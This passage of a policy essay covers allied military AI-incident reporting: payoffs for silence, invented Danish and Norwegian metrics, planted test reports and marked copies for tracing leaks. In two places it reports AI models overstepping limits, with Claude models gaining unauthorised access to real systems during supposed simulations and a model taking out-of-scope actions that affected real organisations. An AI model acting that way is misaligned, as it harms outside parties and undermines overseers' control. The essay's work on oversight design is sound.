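An ally scores three points more by staying silent, whatever the others do. But if all five stay silent, each scores zero instead of five.

The others can change the calculation by refusing to send anything more to a silent ally. The silent ally then collects eight points once, while an honest ally gets five points for every year the exchange lasts. The two strategies earn the same if the exchange lasts 1.6 years on average, which means a 37.5% chance each year that it will continue for another. If the chance is higher, reporting earns more points. If the others take three years to notice the silence, the chance has to be at least 72% for reporting to match silence. An ally therefore has less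 reason to report its failures if it expects politics to end the exchange or expects nobody to notice its silence.

Cutting off a silent ally would make its crews miss warnings that could save their lives and those of the soldiers beside them. A milder penalty would be to keep sending protective advice but withhold detailed results. The model also leaves out what the sender may gain from its own report. If an ally replies that it has seen the same fault and found the cause, filing may be worth the three points even without a penalty.

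A partner that doesn't report an incident may not know about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company disclosed three in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

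The company found the fourth incident because it was preparing its records for an outsider. Allies might benefit similarly from checking samples of one another's raw logs, although a small, cleared team would have to check any classified logs.

### Five figures to track

A small office could oversee an exchange without reading every classified report. Suppose Denmark and Norway each use the same air-defence software for 6,000 hours in a year, and the office collects these invented figures:

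| Measure | Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1 | 12 |
| Typical time from event to notice | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Requests refused | 0 of 3 | 5 of 20 |
| Repeat failures after a warning | 0 | 4 |
| Changes made because of a report | 9 | 2 |

Norway looks safer, faster and more open, but each of its figures could be misleading.

If other allies with the same software file about one report per 1,000 hours, the office should expect about six from Norway. The chance of receiving one or none would be less than 2%. Norway may have better crews or less busy airspace, so the office should ask about its conditions before accusing it of hiding anything.

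Norway's two-hour notice time covers only the event it reported. If Norway left out five others, the average would not reveal the omission. The figure also depends on whether the office counts from the event or from its discovery. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and counting from discovery would leave out that delay. The office should record the time from event to discovery separately from the time from discovery to notice.

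The refusal rate covers only the requests that allies made, and they may have learned not to ask Norway for anything sensitive. Denmark refused a quarter of the requests it received but answered 15, while Norway answered three. The office should also ask recipients whether they could use the answers, because an ally can avoid refusing a request by replying in generalities.

Reports of repeat failures can rise even when a warning works. Suppose a fault caused 20 near misses in Denmark in the year before a warning, and crews recognised and reported two of them. After the warning there were only eight near misses, but crews knew what to look for and reported four. Reports doubled although near misses fell by 60%. If the actual number of failures does not fall, the office has to find out whether the warning arrived late, the crews ignored it or the advice was wrong.

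The last measure, the number of changes made because of a report, best reflects the purpose of the exchange but is the easiest to inflate. Norway's nine changes might be the same sentence added to nine training courses, while one of Denmark's two stops the software from recommending a launch until a second sensor has confirmed the target.

UK AISI, Britain's AI security institute, provides a civilian example of a substantial change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then standard in its hacking tests but no longer is. For a military change, the office should ask for a retest and check whether the supplier had planned the update before the report arrived.

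If ministries know the office will rank them on these figures, they will try to improve the figures instead of the exchange. The office should use the figures only to decide where to ask questions.

In joint exercises, partners can also estimate how many events nobody reported. Suppose the software's operators report eight near misses, a nearby allied radar crew reports ten, and four appear on both lists. If the two groups notice events independently, the operators caught 40% of the radar crew's ten, so their eight reports are probably about 40% of the total, which suggests around 20 near misses. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the most dramatic events.

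### Planted reports and marked copies

The overseeing office can measure delays by planting reports of invented faults, as in the drill suggested for NATO's Maven system. Because it knows when each report entered the exchange, it can see where the report was delayed. For example, a warning may reach the Danish safety centre in an hour and then wait three days for someone to approve its release to the brigade.

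The planted report should ask crews to do something harmless, such as confirm their software version. One official in each country should know about the test and be able to stop it in a real emergency. Afterwards the office has to remove the report from every database, or an AI assistant may later cite the invented fault as real.

One planted report is a weak test of an ally that passes on most warnings. If the ally loses one warning in five at random, ten planted reports have about an 89% chance of revealing at least one loss. But if the office plants too many, crews may treat the next real warning as a drill. Planted reports also can't show whether an ally is honest about its own failures, because they test only how it handles reports from others.

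To trace leaks, the sender can give each recipient a slightly different copy. If five sentences in a smoke report each have two versions, the sender can make 32 distinct copies, one for every NATO member. A leaked extract with only three of those sentences would narrow the source to four countries.

The differences between the allies' copies must not change the meaning, so the sender should vary the word order and leave the numbers alone. If Denmark received a smoke score of 61% and Norway 62%, they would waste time looking for the cause and could no longer pool their data safely. Allies would also have good reason to doubt every later report if they discovered that the sender had told each of them about a different invented weakness to see which one the enemy tried to exploit.

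If Teixeira copied the extracts exactly when he typed them out, marks in the wording would have survived, but marks in the layout would not. A leaker can now have a language model rewrite the text, which would probably remove both kinds of mark. Two recipients can also compare their copies and find the differences. If every reader in Denmark has the same copy, the marks identify only the country, so investigators still need the logs of who opened the file.

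If the leaked copy matches the one sent to Denmark, a Dane may have leaked it, but an enemy could also have stolen it from a Danish network. Until investigators know how the copy got out, the army could stop sending Denmark detailed results. It should keep sending protective advice, because Danish crews may still be working beside the army's drones.
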